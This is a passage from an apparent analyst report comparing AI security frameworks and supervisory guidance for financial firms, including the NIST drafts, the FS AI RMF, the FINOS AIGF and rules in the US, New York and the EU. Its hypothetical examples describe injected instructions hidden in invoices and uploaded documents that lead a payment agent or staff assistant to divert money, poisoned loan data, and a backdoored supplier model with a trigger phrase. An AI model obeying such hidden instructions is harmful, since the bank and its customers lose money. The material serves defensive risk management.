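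Kressel and colleagues also explain when a model itself becomes sensitive. If a model doesn't change when it processes confidential text, it can't leak that text later. If the model does change, for example because the bank fine-tunes it on customers' emails, the bank must assume that somebody could extract the emails from it. The bank should protect copies of the model as strictly as the emails. This is easy to overlook when programmers move a fine-tuned model to a less secure computer for testing.

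Unlike FS-ISAC, Kressel and colleagues discuss the residual risk, and they supply interview questions and answers for assessors. The guide may be less convenient for banks than for federal agencies, because many banks organise their controls around the CRI Profile and would need a second crosswalk, from SP 800-53 to the Profile.

### What a link in a crosswalk can mean

Many crosswalks show only that two entries are related. NIST's set theory relationship mapping is more precise. An analyst treats each entry as a set of requirements and chooses one of five relationships between the two sets. The table compares several entries with the control "payment software refuses any account that a person hasn't confirmed".

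| Relationship of the control to the other entry | Example of the other entry | Does the control satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | No payment leaves until a person has confirmed the account | Yes |
| Superset | Payment software refuses unconfirmed foreign accounts | Yes |
| Subset | Payment software refuses unconfirmed accounts and payments above a set limit | Only in part |
| Intersects | A person confirms every change to a supplier's account, address or tax number | Only in part |
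| No relationship | The model provider encrypts stored prompts | No |

The analyst also records whether the comparison rests on the wording of the two entries, their meaning or their effect.

In a simple crosswalk, the first four rows would all get the same tick. A compliance team might then report that the control satisfies four requirements when it fully satisfies only two. FS-ISAC's tables are simple crosswalks. If the working group had named a relationship for each code, it would probably have noticed that template injection has little to do with prompt injection.

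The type of relationship matters even more when a bank chains crosswalks together, for example from FS-ISAC's list to ATLAS, then to SP 800-53 and then to the CRI Profile. If A is part of B and B is part of C, then A is part of C, but overlaps don't necessarily carry through a chain in this way. The payment control overlaps with the entry about changes to a supplier's details, and that entry overlaps with a rule about keeping postal addresses up to date, but the payment control has nothing to do with postal addresses.

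### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is linking its general security frameworks to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and sets priorities for AI in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks made with AI. The profile is meant to add to existing frameworks, not replace them.

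At a working session in May 2026, NIST showed a sample entry on managing the identities and credentials of users, services and hardware. For securing AI systems, NIST proposed giving this outcome priority 1 and suggested that each AI system have its own traceable identity. For agents, it added that passwords and keys should stay in an approved vault and not in prompts or code. The entry refers to matching items in SP 800-53, ATLAS and OWASP's guidance. A bank that followed these suggestions could tell from its records whether an agent or an employee had drafted a payment.

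People who commented on the draft asked for more on agents. NIST offered three ways to add it: a separate section, additions to every outcome, or changes to selected outcomes. It has not yet published a revised draft, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". (An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", hence the new name.)

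The second project is a set of control overlays. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to one kind of system. To build one, NIST defines a use of AI, assesses its security risks, looks for gaps in the existing controls and tailors controls to fill them. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the overlays will cover five uses: language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI development.

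The overlays supplement ordinary security. In its outline of the overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the SP 800-53 controls for systems of moderate importance, though it invited other suggestions. A small firm without those controls would have to put them in place first or find equivalents.

| NIST document | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft from December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments |
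| Overlay for predictive AI (IR 8605A) | Annotated outline from January 2026 |
| Overlays for generative AI, developers and agents (IR 8605B, C and D) | NIST planned the whole series for 2026 to early 2027 but lists no drafts of these |
| New edition of the attack taxonomy (SP 2400-102) | Draft from 9 November 2026, open for comments until 18 December |

The new edition of the taxonomy focuses on attacks on agents and gives them their own index, according to NIST's announcement (2026). A bank now building a crosswalk from the 2025 edition should expect to revise it. For agents, the bank could sensibly start with SAFE-AI and the AIGF's entries, and add NIST's overlay when it appears.

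### Measuring how much the frameworks cover

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, reviewed frameworks from NIST, MITRE, OWASP and others. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* rates ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and NIST's attack taxonomy as the most specific to AI. It identifies five gaps that recur across the frameworks:

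- how particular attacks exploit weaknesses in AI
- detailed steps for responding to an incident
- links to other security frameworks
- supply-chain weaknesses in data, code and models
- how to establish a model's normal behaviour and notice when it changes

The second gap would matter to a bank that found poisoned records in its fraud model. Its staff would need to know who can withdraw the model, which earlier version to restore and how to screen payments in the meantime. An ordinary intrusion response plan is unlikely to cover this, and CoSAI recommends writing specific procedures for such incidents.

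The review relies on expert judgement and doesn't count the threats covered or missed. It doesn't examine the frameworks written for finance, and it excludes hallucination and data privacy. CoSAI's practical advice, which seems sound, is to start with a general framework such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, add ATLAS for attacks on AI, and then use more specialised lists where needed.

The comparison in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) looks more quantitative because it scores existing frameworks and Cisco's own on seven dimensions, such as supply chain and multi-agent systems.

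| Framework | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| OWASP | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Frameworks from industry | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Cisco | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Cisco sells AI security products, and its researchers chose both the table's dimensions and its scores. One dimension is "unified integration", which is the main selling point of their own framework. They also gave ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, which looks too harsh now, since ATLAS includes attacks that misuse the tools of assistants such as Copilot and Claude. The table helps show that no single older framework covers everything, but it is weak evidence that Cisco's framework does.

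Even a neutral count would be hard to interpret. FS-ISAC has tables for 12 of its 15 threats (80%), but one of the three without a table is excessive agency, which largely determines how much a bank can lose to the invoice attack. A bank would learn more by weighting each threat by the loss it could cause in the bank's own systems.

### Why a mapped control may not work

If a bank maps a control to a threat, it has shown only that the control ought to help. Suppose the bank has mapped controls to 90% of the attacks it faces, has switched them on in 80% of its AI systems, and finds that they stop 70% of attacks where they are running. If these shares are independent, the bank stops:

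0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

That is about half of the attacks, but the bank's managers may see only the 90% figure. An assessor can check the first two figures from documents and settings, but the third requires people to test the complete system by trying to get around the controls.

That figure can also fall after the assessment, for example when a supplier updates the model, a colleague gives the agent another tool, or attackers find wording that the filter doesn't recognise. Kressel and colleagues adapt only three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process (prepare, select and assess) and consider the others, including monitoring, largely unaffected by AI. That was probably too optimistic, because a model's behaviour can change even when the bank's own software stays the same.

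NIST has since put more emphasis on monitoring. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof, which it presented as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems (NIST, 2026). The proof extends to AI the logic Kurt Gödel used to show that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

Continuous monitoring can be simple, as with the weekly test draft to an unconfirmed account. If an update to the payment software disables the check, the test draft goes through, and the bank finds out within a week.

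## Two control frameworks written for financial firms

Matching threats to controls one code at a time is slow. A bank can avoid some of this work by starting from a framework already built for finance, and two are free to use. The FS AI RMF sets out what a firm should achieve in managing all kinds of AI, including their security. The AIGF describes specific risks of generative AI and suggests ways to reduce each one.

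In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, Freas, Werry and Simon (2026) count 12 non-binding practices in the report that the Financial Stability Board released for comment in June 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute and FINOS, which made the two frameworks, each recommended their own work in their replies to the Board, so the replies are partly advocacy.

### The four parts of the FS AI RMF

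The US Treasury released the FS AI RMF on 19 February 2026. More than 100 financial organisations worked on it under the Sector Coordinating Council, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). They ranged from credit unions and community banks to insurers and multinational banks, and NIST also played a large part. The Cyber Risk Institute publishes the result in four parts:

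- a questionnaire that places a firm in one of four stages of AI adoption
- a risk and control matrix, which lists 230 control objectives and the risk that each one addresses
- a guidebook on using the questionnaire and the matrix
- a reference guide with sample controls and evidence for every objective

The reference guide is by far the longest part, at more than 400 pages according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). It gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, or 1,150 controls and 920 examples in all. KPMG stresses that these are illustrations. A bank can meet an objective in other ways, and copying the samples doesn't guarantee that it has met the objective.

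NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has three levels: functions, categories and sub-categories. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* describes the institute's objectives, sample controls and evidence as a "practical fourth tier" below these. The table follows one objective down through the levels.

| Level | Code | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Function | GV | Govern: the firm has a culture of managing risk |
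| Category | GV-1 | Policies and procedures for AI risk are in place, transparent and effective |
| Sub-category | GV-1.1 | The firm understands, manages and documents the legal requirements on AI |
| Control objective | GV-1.1.1 | The firm identifies the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply, builds them into "policies, procedures, and operations governing AI", and checks compliance as they change |

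The bottom row is the easiest to check. An auditor could pick a rule that changed last year and ask to see which procedure the bank updated. It would be much harder to test whether the bank has "a culture of managing risk".

The 230 objectives are divided unevenly among NIST's four functions.

| Function | Subject | Objectives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and culture | 81 | 35% |
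| Map | Each system's purpose, setting and possible harms | 47 | 20% |
| Measure | Testing and tracking risks | 59 | 26% |
| Manage | Choosing responses to risks and carrying them out | 43 | 19% |

### How a firm's stage sets its list

A firm starts with the questionnaire, comparing its practices with written statements on six subjects: the business impact of AI, governance, how it deploys AI, its use of third-party AI, its goals, and how sensitive and critical its data are. The answers place the firm in one of four stages, which KPMG describes roughly as follows.

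| Stage | What AI does in the business | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Plays no part in critical functions or decisions | Older systems, with no modern AI or in-house models |
| Minimal | Helps with non-critical tasks | Isolated tools that don't face customers or handle sensitive data |
| Evolving | Drives some outcomes, but not critical decisions | Wider use of AI and data, still without in-house models |
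| Embedded | Works autonomously in critical functions | Autonomous decisions with sensitive data or in-house models |

Only 21 objectives apply at the Initial stage. The number rises with each stage until all 230 apply at Embedded.

This works well for a firm that adopts AI gradually, but less well for one that buys a single powerful system. For example, a credit union with 40 employees might license a fraud model, let it hold suspicious payments automatically, and use no other AI. The model makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data in a critical function, which fits Embedded, but everything else about the firm fits Initial or Minimal.

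If the credit union chooses Embedded, it has to consider 230 objectives, many of them about work its supplier does. If it chooses Minimal, it may skip controls on a system that can freeze its members' money. A reasonable compromise would be to use the Minimal list for the firm as a whole and the full list only for the fraud model.

The stage can also go out of date. A bank might fill in the questionnaire in January, when its assistant only summarises invoices, and then let the assistant start drafting payments in June. Staff relying on the January answers would have no reason to look at the objectives that now apply, so the bank should repeat the questionnaire whenever it gives an AI system new powers.

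### The objectives that concern attackers

Only a minority of the objectives deal directly with attackers, since the framework also covers fairness, transparency, legal compliance and other topics. The matrix assigns each objective one main principle of trustworthy AI, so a security team can pick out those assigned to security and resilience.

That shortcut will miss some useful objectives because, as KPMG notes, several principles may apply to one objective in practice. For example, a data quality objective could have validity and reliability as its main principle, but checking incoming data also defends against the bribed employee who added 2,000 fictitious florists to a bank's loan data.

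Another way in is through NIST's sub-categories, which the matrix keeps. The most relevant are these five:

- Measure 2.7, on evaluating a system's security and resilience
- Govern 6.1 and 6.2, on policies for third parties and on plans for when their data or systems fail
- Manage 3.1 and 3.2, on monitoring third-party resources and pre-trained models

Sub-categories generally contain three to five objectives each. If these five sub-categories are typical, a rough estimate is that they contain 15 to 25 objectives, or about 7–11% of the total. A bank would want to add some objectives on data, access and monitoring.

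According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the objectives for data include lineage, a record of where data came from and how they have changed. Those for models include independent validation and checks for drift, a gradual change in behaviour. The firm says the objectives on access cover the identities of software as well as people, and those on suppliers cover the exchange of documents, audit rights and the events that require a supplier to report an incident.

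In the florist case, lineage records would show which versions of the loan model were trained on the vendor's file. Audit rights would let the bank ask who at the vendor can add records. Neither would reveal on its own that the florists were fictitious.

The Cyber Risk Institute asked the Board to define AI red-teaming and to distinguish it from penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a firm's network. It describes red-teaming as work by people from several disciplines who simulate realistic attacks and failures throughout a system's life. The distinction matters for the payment agent because a penetration tester might find no way to log in to the bank's systems, while anyone who can email an invoice can still try to instruct the agent.

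The institute also asked the Board to mention an AI bill of materials, which would extend a bank's inventory of software components to the data sources behind each use of AI.

### The AI Lexicon

The Treasury released the AI Lexicon, a glossary of common AI concepts, capabilities and risk categories, alongside the FS AI RMF. The Treasury said that inconsistent terms had made AI harder to govern and oversee. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* adds that the glossary is meant to help legal, technical and business staff understand one another.

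FS-ISAC and FINOS define "jailbreak" differently. A shared glossary would solve problems like this, but only if firms put its definitions into their incident forms and contracts. Usage also keeps changing. The Cyber Risk Institute has since proposed "confabulation" as a refinement of "hallucination", for false answers that are internally consistent and seem logical. A bank that adopted the new term midyear would have to reclassify its earlier incidents before comparing them with later ones.

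### The AIGF from first draft to version 3

FINOS took a more incremental approach, releasing a first draft of its framework on 1 October 2024 (FINOS, 2024). In May 2025, Eberhardt (2025) reported in *New Project Announcement* that the framework had left the working group where it began and become its own open-source project.

Version 1 followed in June 2025. Eberhardt (2025), in *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*, counted 34 risks and mitigations and nearly 34,000 words, though FINOS later gave the number of risks and mitigations as 30. Version 2 added the six pairs of agent risks and mitigations in November 2025.

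Version 3, dated 26 October 2026, contains 24 risks: 11 operational, 10 security, and three regulatory and compliance. The codes run from RI-01 to RI-30, with six numbers missing. The mitigation on fixing model versions still refers to one of the missing codes, RI-11. A bank that copies AIGF codes into its own records should check that each one is still in the catalogue.

Five of the ten security risks come from version 2 and concern agents: authorisation bypass, tool chain manipulation, MCP server compromise, state persistence poisoning and credential harvesting. These are the others:

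| Code | Risk | Example based on FINOS's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| RI-02 | Information leaked to a vector store | Somebody searches a bank's document index for a merger and infers from the matches that the bank is discussing it |
| RI-08 | Tampering with a foundation model | A supplier's model ignores its safeguards when a trigger phrase appears |
| RI-09 | Data poisoning | Altered labels teach a model to approve fraudulent payments |
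| RI-10 | Prompt injection | Hidden text in a market report changes the summary that an analyst reads |
| RI-30 | Compromised skills and plug-ins | An honest author's skill makes a coding assistant install a package that has since become malicious |

The vector store in the top row is the index behind many RAG assistants. It holds each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that software can find passages with similar meanings. FINOS cites research that recovered much of the original text from embeddings, even though the numbers look meaningless to a person. A bank should therefore protect the index as strictly as the documents.

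For agents, FINOS also distinguishes MCP servers on a network from those that run on an employee's own computer. A bank can require authentication and encrypted connections for a remote server, but a local one typically has neither and runs with all of the employee's permissions. A bank that approved "MCP servers" as a single category could apply its controls only to the remote servers, which are safer, and assume that it had covered the local ones too.

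A security team that reads only the security group will miss a few attacks. The operational group includes denial of wallet and the risk that one compromised agent misleads others, and the regulatory group includes leaks to a hosted model.

The larger gap is that the AIGF has no entry for evasion, because its scope is generative AI. Its entry on poisoning does mention fraud and credit models. For its fraud score, a bank would have to combine the FS AI RMF with a technical source such as NIST's attack taxonomy.

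### Prompt injection, from risk to mitigation

The entry for prompt injection, RI-10, describes direct and indirect attacks and gives financial examples. It links to OWASP's Top 10 and to the ATLAS entry for prompt injection. FS-ISAC's table does not include the code for that ATLAS entry. Three of the mitigations are closely relevant to prompt injection.

| Mitigation | What FINOS recommends | Limits that FINOS acknowledges |
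|---|---|---|
| MI-03, filtering | Check prompts, answers and the data that go into the document index; consider a second model as a judge | Fixed word lists miss subtle attacks, and attackers can often get round instructions in the prompt |
| MI-05, acceptance testing | Before launch, test for prompt injection, hallucination and bias; record the results; have the business owner sign | Answers vary, so the tests need quality thresholds instead of exact matches |
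| MI-17, AI firewall | Inspect traffic between users, models, agents and tools; enforce rules on what agents may do | The technology is new, and a firm may have to combine several tools |

The advice is practical enough for engineers to use. For example, FINOS points out that filtering an assistant's answers conflicts with streaming them word by word, because a filter can judge an answer properly only when it is complete. A bank could wait for the whole answer before showing it, but this makes the assistant feel slow. It could instead stream the answer and delete it if the filter finds a problem, but the user may already have read it. Waiting is probably better for an assistant that can read personnel files, and streaming for one that explains opening hours.

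FINOS suggests that a pass rate below 100% is likely to be acceptable for applications built on language models. That makes sense for answer quality. If an assistant explains 97 of 100 account rules correctly, the bank may decide to launch it and correct the rest. But an agent that drafts a payment to a criminal in three of 100 injection tests has a serious flaw. The bank should set separate pass marks for answer quality and payment security, and allow no failures in which a payment reaches an unconfirmed account.

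FINOS also links its risks and mitigations to outside rules and guidance. In its index of references, it links an entry on cybersecurity and data protection to eight risks and eight mitigations. The risks include prompt injection but not tool chain manipulation, the category that best fits the invoice attack. FINOS lists that category under a different entry, on managing advanced AI systems.

The eight mitigations belong to the entry as a whole, so the links don't show which mitigation helps against which risk. Encrypting stored data is one of the eight, but it doesn't stop an injected instruction. Acceptance testing would reveal the problem but isn't on the list. A bank should use the index to find relevant entries and then read those entries.

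FINOS includes the year in each OWASP code so that readers can tell which list it refers to. LLM03, for example, means supply-chain weaknesses in the 2025 list but excessive agency in the 2026 list.

### Machine-readable controls

FINOS's *Response to Consultation* argues that banks waste money when each writes its own controls for the same principles, and that supervisors then can't compare the results. It asks the Board to recognise "governance as code", meaning libraries of controls that software can read and check.

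FINOS's main tool for this is the Common Architecture Language Model (CALM), which is a format for describing systems, not an AI model. Engineers describe a system's components and connections in a structured text file and attach controls to each component. Once the bank approves the file, software can compare it with what engineers deploy. FINOS considers this especially useful when AI agents write code, because deployed systems can then drift further from the approved design.

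In the payment agent example, the bank approves a design in March that gives the agent two tools, one for looking up suppliers and one for drafting payments. The bank also records in the file that the agent cannot edit the supplier ledger. In June, a programmer adds a third tool that can edit the ledger, to save staff some typing. Before the update goes live, a program compares the agent's tools with the approved list, finds the extra one and stops the release. If the bank relied on an annual review of a written policy instead, the agent could edit the ledger for months before anyone noticed.

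The method works only for statements that software can test, such as "The agent has no permission to edit the ledger." Many of the AIGF's mitigations are written as ordinary prose, so a bank has to turn them into exact rules first. For example, FINOS advises filtering sensitive data "meticulously", which software can't test until somebody decides which data count as sensitive and how many misses the bank will tolerate. The comparison also can't find flaws in the approved design. If the bank had approved the ledger tool in March, the same program would have allowed it.

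A FINOS demonstration based on loan approvals combines the AIGF and CALM with Fluxnova, software that runs business processes and provides approval checkpoints, dual authorisation and a way to stop the process. The demonstration helps show how the parts fit together, but it doesn't test them against an attacker.

### One assistant under both frameworks

Suppose a bank lets suppliers upload product documents, which an AI assistant for staff can search. A criminal uploads a document with hidden text instructing the assistant to tell staff that a supplier has changed its bank account. The two frameworks would lead the bank to protect the assistant in different ways.

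| Question | FS AI RMF | AIGF |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the bank start? | With the adoption stage of the whole firm | With the assistant and the risks that fit its use |
| How does it identify the problem? | By choosing among objectives on security, testing, data and suppliers | By reading RI-10, which describes hidden instructions in documents |
| What does it do? | Assigns each objective an owner and meets it with sample controls or its own | Filters uploads and answers, tests injection before launch and limits what the assistant can do |
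| What evidence does it keep? | Proof for each objective, with four examples as a guide | Test cases and results, logs of detected attacks and a signed acceptance |
| What could it overlook? | This particular attack, if staff choose only general security controls | The bank's other assistants, if only one team uses the catalogue |

With the FS AI RMF alone, the bank's head of risk could assign the assistant an owner, arrange independent validation and obtain documents from the model's supplier. These steps are useful, but staff might consider a general security objective met because the bank runs a penetration test every year, even though nobody had tested the assistant with a malicious upload.

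If a bank used only the AIGF, its engineers would be more likely to try an attack on its AI assistant. They might write 200 documents with hidden instructions, upload them to a test copy of the assistant and record how many changed its answers. If 14 did, they could improve the filter, stop the assistant from giving out bank details and repeat the test. Another department might launch a similar assistant without any such test, because no one had required it across the bank.

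The two frameworks work well together because the same record can serve both. The engineers' test results become evidence for the relevant FS AI RMF objective, and the bank can then ask every department for similar results. The telephone check on new account details would limit the loss if the assistant still gave a false number.

### Which firms each framework suits

A small bank that buys its AI should probably start with the FS AI RMF. At an early stage, the bank has a fairly short list to consider, and the Cyber Risk Institute provides a quick-start guide. The bank can then borrow individual mitigations from the AIGF. MI-07, the mitigation on contracts, contains questions the bank can ask a supplier without needing engineers: whether the supplier stores prompts, for how long, and whether it trains models on them.

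MI-10, which covers keeping a model at a fixed version, is also useful for a small bank. FINOS recommends asking suppliers for advance notice of a new version and for the right to stay on the tested one while the bank checks it. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get both, but it can at least find out what the supplier offers before signing.

A large bank has good reason to use both frameworks. Its risk managers need to show that hundreds of AI systems meet the same standard, and the FS AI RMF suits that purpose. The Cyber Risk Institute says it has linked the framework to the CRI Profile and to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a bank that uses either can extend its current assessments instead of starting a separate process. The bank's engineers, who need to know what to build and test, will get more from the AIGF. Someone would have to maintain the links between the two sets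 of codes and update them with each new version.

A vendor's choice of framework depends on its product. A vendor that sells a language-model assistant could use the AIGF to design it and organise its evidence by FS AI RMF objective, since the FS AI RMF is meant for suppliers as well as financial firms. If 40 banks each send the vendor 100 questions of their own, it has 4,000 to answer, but it can reuse most of its answers if they all ask about the same 100 objectives. Each bank would still have to test the assistant with its own documents and permissions.

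A vendor of fraud scores would get much less from the AIGF because of its focus on generative AI.

### Length and self-assessment

The most obvious objection to the FS AI RMF is its length. At four hours per objective, an employee would need 920 hours, or about half a working year, to review all 230, not counting time to fix any problems. Its makers say few firms need to use them all. In the U.S. Treasury's announcement, the institute's chief executive, Josh Magri, called the framework essential for both community and multinational institutions and pointed to its guidance for different stages of adoption.

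That answer is only partly convincing, because size isn't among the six subjects in the institute's questionnaire. Buying one product could leave the 40-person credit union facing the same 230 objectives as a multinational bank. Yet in its reply to the Board, the institute praised rules that take account of an institution's size, so that small firms don't bear costs designed for large ones.

The AIGF is long too. Version 1 was as long as a short book, and FINOS has since added much more. It is easier to use in pieces, because an engineer worried about one risk can read only that entry and its mitigations.

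A related objection is that firms assess themselves. A bank that classifies itself as Minimal has fewer objectives to meet than one that classifies itself as Evolving, so the staff who would have to meet them have a reason to choose the lower stage. But FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* argues that a firm's classification affects its exposure to supervisors and lawsuits. If the bank's agent sends a large sum to a criminal, the bank may have to explain why it had described its use of AI as non-critical.

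The bank can reduce this problem with little effort by writing down the reasons for each answer and having someone outside the AI team check them. The same problem can arise with the AIGF. It has no stages, but FINOS suggests that firms use a short procedure to decide which risks are relevant to each system. A team that doesn't realise its assistant reads external documents could wrongly skip the risk of indirect prompt injection.

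### Paperwork and testing

Detailed frameworks can also encourage firms to produce documents instead of testing their systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that a bank is in a weaker position if its answer to an examiner is in a policy binder rather than a system log. It calls the FS AI RMF a "systems blueprint" and not a checklist, but in practice the framework could be used as either. Depending on how strict its reviewers are, a bank could meet an objective on security testing with a signed policy that requires tests, or it could have to show the results.

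The Cyber Risk Institute wants firms to rely more on continuous monitoring and experts' spot checks than on traditional software tests, because a generative system can give different answers to the same question. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but spot checks on documents find rare attacks as slowly as random checks on payments do. The bank has to create malicious documents itself to find out how its assistant responds to them.

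Some language models write out their reasoning before they act, and the Board's draft suggested keeping this reasoning as a record. FINOS wants firms to log decisions and actions instead, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. After a fraudulent payment, for example, an investigator would learn more from a log showing that the agent read a certain invoice and then drafted a payment to a new account than from the agent's own explanation.

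FINOS also argues that evidence should support a claim about a defined context, not a general claim that a system is safe. For the staff assistant, a useful statement would be "none of 200 malicious uploads changed a bank account in an answer, using the June version of the model". Saying that "the assistant is secure against prompt injection" would go well beyond the evidence and give staff no reason to repeat the test when the model changes.

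### Uptake and effect on incidents

It is hard to tell how many firms use either framework. The closest figure is for the institute's older product, the CRI Profile, which nearly 50 financial institutions use, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*. More than 100 organisations helped to write the FS AI RMF, but they may not all use it, because reviewing every AI system against 230 objectives is much more work than sending an employee to a working group.

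In an advertisement for training courses, FINOS describes the AIGF as emerging as the "leading industry standard", but doesn't say how many users it has. FINOS has at least made some effort to encourage adoption. *2 Weeks Out* (Borella, 2026) announced training for leaders in June 2026 to help firms prove to supervisors that their AI systems are safe, fair and auditable. Interest in such courses suggests demand for guidance, but it doesn't show how many firms have changed their controls.

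Evidence on results is even weaker. In their replies to the Board, neither body offered data showing that firms using its framework have fewer or smaller incidents. The FS AI RMF was only months old, which partly explains its lack of data.

Counting incidents may never show whether a framework works. Suppose 50 banks adopt one, and each would normally have one AI security incident every five years, or ten a year across the group. If the framework prevents half of them, the group should expect five a year. But even if the framework had no effect, the group would have five or fewer incidents about one year in 15, so one good year would be only modest evidence that it works. Banks that adopt a framework may also look harder for incidents and report more of them, which would make the framework appear harmful.

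Tests would give a clearer answer sooner. A group of banks could run several hundred malicious documents against their assistants before adopting a framework, then run them again a year later, reworded so that filters couldn't just recognise the old attacks. Banks that hadn't yet adopted the framework could run the same tests for comparison, since models and filters might improve over the year anyway.

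## What financial supervisors expect

Few supervisors have binding rules on attacks against AI. Most apply their existing rules on cyber security, model risk, outsourcing and resilience, and expect each firm to show that its AI systems comply. For example, a bank that tests its AI assistants with malicious documents can show the results to its supervisor.

The voluntary frameworks can supply some of the evidence. EU law requires a bank to test the systems behind its critical functions every year but doesn't mention attacks such as instructions hidden in invoices. A bank that used the AIGF to help test its payment agent against such attacks could give an inspector the results. But if some attacks succeeded and nobody fixed the agent, the results would only be evidence of the bank's failure.

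### US guidance on model risk

From 2011, US banks managed their models under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew older papers on credit scoring and on models that detect money laundering.

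The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers statistical models and most predictive AI, such as a bank's fraud score. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a payment agent, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to decide for themselves how to handle agentic AI.

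The guidance has little legal force. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. For example, a bank that lost heavily because it never checked its loan model could face action for an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

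The guidance does not name any attacks on AI, but some of the practices it describes would help against them. Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what later happened, would expose the 2,000 fictitious florists once their loans defaulted. The money would already be lost, but the lender could stop the next round of lending. The agencies also recommend a critical assessment of data quality, which could catch the florists sooner if the reviewer considers fraud as well as honest error.

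Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a spring 2026 OCC report that lists data poisoning and cybersecurity threats among the challenges of advanced AI. In April, US banking agencies announced plans to ask banks formally about their use of generative and agentic AI. By June, regulators were already questioning banks in private but weren't yet being prescriptive, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

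### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners. OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's term, and aims the framework mainly at generative and agentic systems. The framework has 16 components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Under it, examiners should consider how AI changes existing categories of risk, such as credit and operational risk, rather than treat AI as a separate category.

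The OCC's framework creates no enforceable requirements or new supervisory expectations, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, since it indicates what an examiner may ask about.

Its central principle is that a system's risk depends more on the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight than on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The same principle applies to the invoice attack. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to exploit.

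The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and must have the authority and practical ability to intervene. If an agent sends 30 payments a minute and the person watching takes two minutes to read an alert and press stop, 60 more payments will have gone out, so the bank also needs a spending limit.

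In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that about 79% of US banks answer to state agencies as well as federal supervisors, and that the state agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

### New York's letter on AI and cyber security

In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to the firms it licenses to explain how its existing cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, applies to AI. The letter adds no requirements, but Part 500 is binding and the department regularly fines firms for breaking it.

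The department describes four risks. Two are attacks that use AI: deepfakes and other social engineering, and faster or more capable hacking. The others are theft of the large amounts of private data that AI systems hold, and weaknesses at suppliers. It does not list poisoning or evasion.

Under the letter, firms should choose login methods that a deepfake can't defeat, such as a physical security key instead of a voice check. Those that use AI products should also consider watching for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract private data, and blocking staff from typing such data into public chatbots. Following this advice closely would protect a bank better against data leaking from its staff assistant than against instructions hidden in an invoice.

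### The European Union's two laws

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to almost all EU financial firms since 17 January 2025. Its duties on security, testing, incidents and suppliers cover AI systems because these are information technology, though it doesn't name any attacks on AI. If poisoned records disrupted a bank's payments badly enough to count as a major incident, the bank would have to notify its supervisor within a day of learning of it.

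BaFin, the German financial supervisor, published guidance in December 2025 on applying DORA to AI. It covers an AI system from its data and development through operation to retirement, including attacks specific to AI such as data poisoning. The guidance is useful to German banks because it helps them relate DORA's general requirements to a technical catalogue such as the AIGF. It is non-binding, so the banks' duties still come from DORA.

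The EU's AI Act is more explicit about attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, safeguards must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, though a hidden instruction is arguably an input designed to make a model err.

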